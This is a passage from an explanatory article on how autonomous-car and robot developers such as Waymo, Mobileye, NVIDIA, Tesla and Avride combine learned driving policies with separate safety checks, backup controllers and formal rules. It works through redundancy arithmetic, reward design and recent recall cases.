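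The policy plans a *trajectory*, which is a path with a time attached to each point. A separate layer of software in the car checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop", but also says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A limit can be hard even if the software that checks it is approximate. For example, if the layer has learned to estimate how close a trajectory comes to a cyclist, that estimate can be wrong, just as a learned barrier function can.

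The layer may also share some of the policy's mistakes. In the 2025 description, the same model generates the trajectories and the signals for validating them. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, both the plan and the check could fail to account for her. Waymo calls the layer independent, but doesn't explain in these accounts whether the layer has its own perception software or how often it rejects a plan.

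### Mobileye's formal rules

Mobileye says its policy learns by *self-play*, in which simulated cars, buses and pedestrians interact on maps of real roads. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learners affect one another's results. The simulator works directly with what the sensors would report instead of producing realistic images, and Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) says it can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. However, this training can't show whether the cameras would have spotted those road users.

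In Mobileye's car, formal safety rules based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limit what the policy may do. The car uses a large model that interprets images for advice about unusual scenes, but Mobileye keeps generative models out of the part that controls safety. Mobileye says on its safety page that the rules guarantee its car will never cause an accident.

That guarantee covers decisions, not perception. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS assumes the software detects every road user and the system never malfunctions. Mobileye therefore sets a separate target for how rarely perception may fail, and tries to meet it with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Suppose each channel misses one critical object in 10,000. If their mistakes are independent,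 both miss the same object with probability

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

But if one in every 100 of the camera channel's misses has a cause, such as heavy spray, that also makes the other channel miss the object, the pair misses at least one object in a million. That is a hundred times as many as if the two channels failed independently.

The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. In one scheme described by Mobileye, the car follows the camera if the radar agrees and the lidar if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, this is a majority vote among the three sensors. The table below assumes that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one clear scene in 1,000, independently of the others.

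| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| at least two sensors | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| all three sensors | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms. A majority vote reduces the need for such a delay, although these figures also depend on the mistakes being independent.

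### NVIDIA's penalties and guardrails

NVIDIA supplies chips, software and driving models to other companies. Its Alpamayo models take camera images and produce a trajectory and a written explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained one of these models to imitate human driving, using 80,000 hours of recordings, and then improved it with reinforcement learning on recorded clips. The reward favours trajectories close to the human driver's and penalizes collisions and jerky movements. It also scores the explanation and whether the trajectory matches it.

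For each clip, the model produces several answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Trajectories with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If no trajectory in the group collides, the collision penalty is zero for all of them and doesn't affect the comparison. The model can therefore learn about collisions only from clips where some of its trajectories collide and others don't, and such clips become rarer as it improves.

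In simulations of 75 difficult scenes, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned trajectories without explanations. Other road users replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

A newer NVIDIA tool, AlpaGym, lets a model learn from the consequences of its own driving in simulation. The example reward in an NVIDIA guide gives progress a weight of 1, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road. Suppose progress is measured from 0 to 1 over a 20-second scene. A bolder policy that gains an extra 0.2 per scene then scores higher as long as it adds fewer than one collision per 50 scenes, or about one every 17 minutes. NVIDIA presents this reward as a deliberately simple starting point, but a car trained with it would need something else to keep it safe.

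NVIDIA pairs the learned driving system with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning, and adds rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. The operating system meets the strictest class of ISO 26262, which is evidence that a fault in one program won't spread to the vehicle's controls. This certification isn't evidence that the network's plans are good.

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, Alpamayo models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller networks for vehicles. A smaller network may behave differently in rare situations, so tests of an Alpamayo model don't show how a particular car will drive, and each developer has to test its own network.

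### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve rely more on a single network. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who run a competitor, classify Tesla's approach as camera-only and *end-to-end*, meaning one jointly trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Tesla describes its system similarly. In October 2025 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, also described a learned simulator that Tesla can use for testing and reinforcement learning. Tesla releases the policy in numbered software versions and publishes crash statistics, but it has said much less about any component that could overrule the network.

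Alex Kendall, who worked on the 2018 lane-following experiment, one of the early experiments on real cars, co-founded Wayve. The company now relies heavily on recorded driving and has built models that generate artificial driving video for training and testing. Its public accounts also don't make clear how much control a separate checker has over the network. Neither company offers a mathematical guarantee like Mobileye's.

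### Compared with a barrier filter

The most common arrangement combines a learned planner, a simpler checking layer and a backup way to stop the car. Robotaxis usually carry a second braking system and a second computer that can stop the car. These help when a part breaks, but not when the software plans to drive through a gap that is too small, because then neither braking system receives a command to brake.

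| | Planner with a checking layer | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | usually a trajectory several seconds long | the next action |
| What it does with an unsafe proposal | rejects it and uses another plan, often braking | changes it as little as possible |
| Where the limits come from | traffic rules, physics, sometimes learned judgements | a function $h$ with an invariant set |
| What its developer can prove | depends on the checker; RSS has a proof, a learned checker usually doesn't | the machine stays in the set while the assumptions hold |
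| If the main sensors miss someone | a second sensing channel may help | the filter fails too, unless it has its own sensors |
| If a computer or brake fails | backup hardware may stop the car | outside the proof |

The two designs can be combined. A barrier filter could serve as the checking layer, and a car with such a filter could also have backup brakes.

Rejecting a whole plan can be rough on passengers, so having a second plan ready can matter as much as detecting that the first is bad. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several ways of checking plans when the main planner was faulty. A checker based on RSS had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, and it couldn't get the car moving again in tests where an object stayed in front. A system that could switch between several planning channels needed such hard braking in only one type of test, and only at speeds above 10 metres per second.

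One can prove properties of such a switch without understanding the planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats the planner as a component that may run only while certain conditions hold. When a condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over, and the proof covers that controller and the moment of switching. A backup barrier function relies on similar reasoning. For its example of a car that has to pull over, the paper proves both a strong guarantee and a weaker one, so the car may still have a guarantee if an assumption fails.

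### Robot arms with a separate safety controller

Industrial robot arms have used a version of this arrangement for years. The main controller moves the joints and can take its commands from a learned policy. A separate *safety-rated controller* measures the position and speed of the joints through two channels. It stops the arm if the arm exceeds a limit an engineer set during installation or if the readings from the two channels don't match. It can also stop the arm when a light curtain or laser scanner detects a person.

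This controller usually stops the robot when it breaks a limit, whereas a barrier filter changes the command to the nearest safe one. Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second and the policy commands 1.4. A filter would reduce the command to 1, but the safety controller would stop the arm once it exceeded the limit. Because every stop interrupts work, engineers can add an ordinary software limit at, say, 0.9 metres per second. If a bug disables that limit, the safety controller still works.

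The safety controller doesn't run the policy or use its output, so a new policy can't change the limits. But it only protects against dangers that its inputs measure. It can't distinguish a knife from a sponge in the gripper, and it won't stop the arm from dropping a heavy box on someone's foot if the arm stays within its speed limit.

### Legged robots

Legged robots can't rely on this separation as fully, because their policies may also keep them balanced. Agility Robotics trains the network that controls the whole body of Digit, its warehouse humanoid, in simulation, where the network gains decades of experience in a few days. In 2025 the company added a safety-rated controller and a category 1 stop. In its early warehouse jobs, Digit worked only in areas closed to people.

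Boston Dynamics gives reinforcement learning a smaller role in Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. A policy trained in simulation adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which calculates the robot's steps. The company tests new versions on physical robots before releasing them. It also tells users to keep people at least 2 metres from a moving Spot. Distance therefore protects bystanders, rather than any guarantee that the robot won't fall, and neither company claims such a guarantee.

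Mobileye is buying Mentee Robotics, a humanoid robot maker, and says Mentee also trains its robots in simulation first. The announcement describes the robot's hands and learning ability but gives no details of a safety controller.

Some of the protection may shift from the robot to sensors in the building. Futurum's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* describes a robot safety system that includes sensing from outside the robot. A ceiling camera could detect a person hidden from the robot behind a shelf, but the robot would then depend on that camera and its connection.

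### Would a distance constraint have prevented the Avride crashes?

Avride's robotaxis carry passengers in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes four kinds of failure, which a distance constraint would address to different degrees.

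| What the car did | Would a distance constraint help? |
|---|---|
| changed lanes into or in front of a nearby vehicle | yes, if the software knew where the vehicle was |
| failed to slow for a slow or stopped vehicle ahead | yes, under the same condition |
| failed to slow for a vehicle entering its lane | partly, because the gap may already be too short when the vehicle enters |
| hit a stationary object sticking out into the lane | only if the software detected the object and its outline |

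In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles over the first kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". It isn't clear from this explanation whether the sensors failed to detect the other vehicle or the planner miscalculated the gap. A barrier filter could correct a planning error, but not a sensing error, because it would rely on the same sensor data.

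Suppose the sensors were right and the filter had to keep the car at least half a metre from any vehicle beside it. If the policy sets the car's sideways speed directly, $h$ is the gap minus 0.5 metres, and with α = 0.5 the car may close the gap at no more than $0.5\,h$ metres per second. That limit is 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 1.5 metres, and 0.1 metres per second when the gap is 0.7 metres. A normal lane change covers 3.5 metres in about five seconds, an average of 0.7 metres per second, so the filter would slow the manoeuvre early and keep the vehicles apart.

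Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14150* records a February crash in which an Avride car in slow traffic began to move left while a pickup truck was passing on that side. A filter with the truck's correct position would probably have kept the car in its lane until the truck had passed.

Avride's remedy resembles a hard constraint added afterwards. Updates between January and March 2026 restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes whenever the software identified a possible conflict. All affected cars had the updates by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. Avride later concluded that the updates had fixed the problem.

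The human operators were a weak safeguard here. A 1-metre gap that closes at 0.7 metres per second lasts 1.4 seconds, barely enough time for an attentive person to notice the movement and turn the wheel. Avride has since added a collision warning for the operators.

Some manoeuvres are dangerous even if they don't break a distance rule. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because cars sometimes crossed a lane line near a junction and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, though no collisions had occurred. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes. The nearest oncoming vehicle might still have been far away when the car stopped, but there was a danger that its driver wouldn't react. A constraint that prevented this behaviour would need to cover where the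 car may stop, as well as how close it may come to others.

### Is more training enough?

The case for relying on training is that nobody can write rules for everything that happens on a road. When engineers divide driving into separate modules, they have to decide in advance what information passes between the modules, and something important may be lost. *Alpamayo-R1* gives this as a reason for end-to-end training, but says such systems remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations. Waymo found that its early collection of specialized models became too hard to maintain and replaced it with fewer, larger ones.

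Supporters of this approach can add that a badly designed constraint also causes harm. For example, a checker that brakes hard for a plastic bag may get the car hit from behind. The public cares how often the car crashes, and developers can measure that without proving anything about its parts.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show whether safety comes from the large learned policy or the checking layer, because its cars have both. Without knowing how often the layer intervenes, outsiders can't tell how much it contributes. Waymo considers the layer essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the largest AI models still make things up, and that a car can't just try again when that happens.

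The most detailed argument against relying on scale comes from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the observation that a network's error often falls very slowly as data increases, roughly as

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-0.1}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. To make the error 10,000 times smaller, a developer would need $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ times as much data. They attribute the slow improvement to the large number of rare situations and to the many acceptable ways of driving through each one. The calculation is less alarming than it looks, because it assumes that developers keep collecting the same kind of data. Searching for rare events or simulating them can improve the rate, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge.

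Their other objection, that training can leave rare failures uncorrected, is harder to answer. Suppose a motorcyclist lies in the road facing traffic in one trip out of 10 million, and the car fails every time. This adds only 0.0000001 failures per trip to the average, so training is unlikely to correct it. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would meet the situation about once every 20 weeks and fail each time.

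Mobileye's remedy is to search for the type of situation with the worst average result, and train on that:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a type of situation, $G(s)$ produces variations of it, and $\ell$ is the error of the network $f_\theta$ on an example $x$ with the correct answer $y$. An AI agent proposes a description such as "pedestrian with hidden legs", finds or generates matching images, and checks whether the network keeps failing on them. The objective lies between an expected-cost constraint and a hard one. It averages the error over variations of a situation, so one mislabelled image can't dominate training, but not across situations, so good results on easy roads can't offset a consistent failure on fallen motorcyclists. The method still misses any situation that the agent never describes.

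Mobileye wants this kind of training in addition to its formal rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a car should fail no more often than human drivers and should also avoid unreasonable risks that a good average failure rate would hide.

Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA agree that a car needs both large-scale training and a separate check, but they disagree about whether the check may also be learned. A learned check could, in principle, recognize a flooded road or a closed lane, which a rule about distances would miss. However, its developer can only estimate from tests how often it will fail, whereas a formal rule fails only when one of its assumptions is false or its definition of safety leaves something out.
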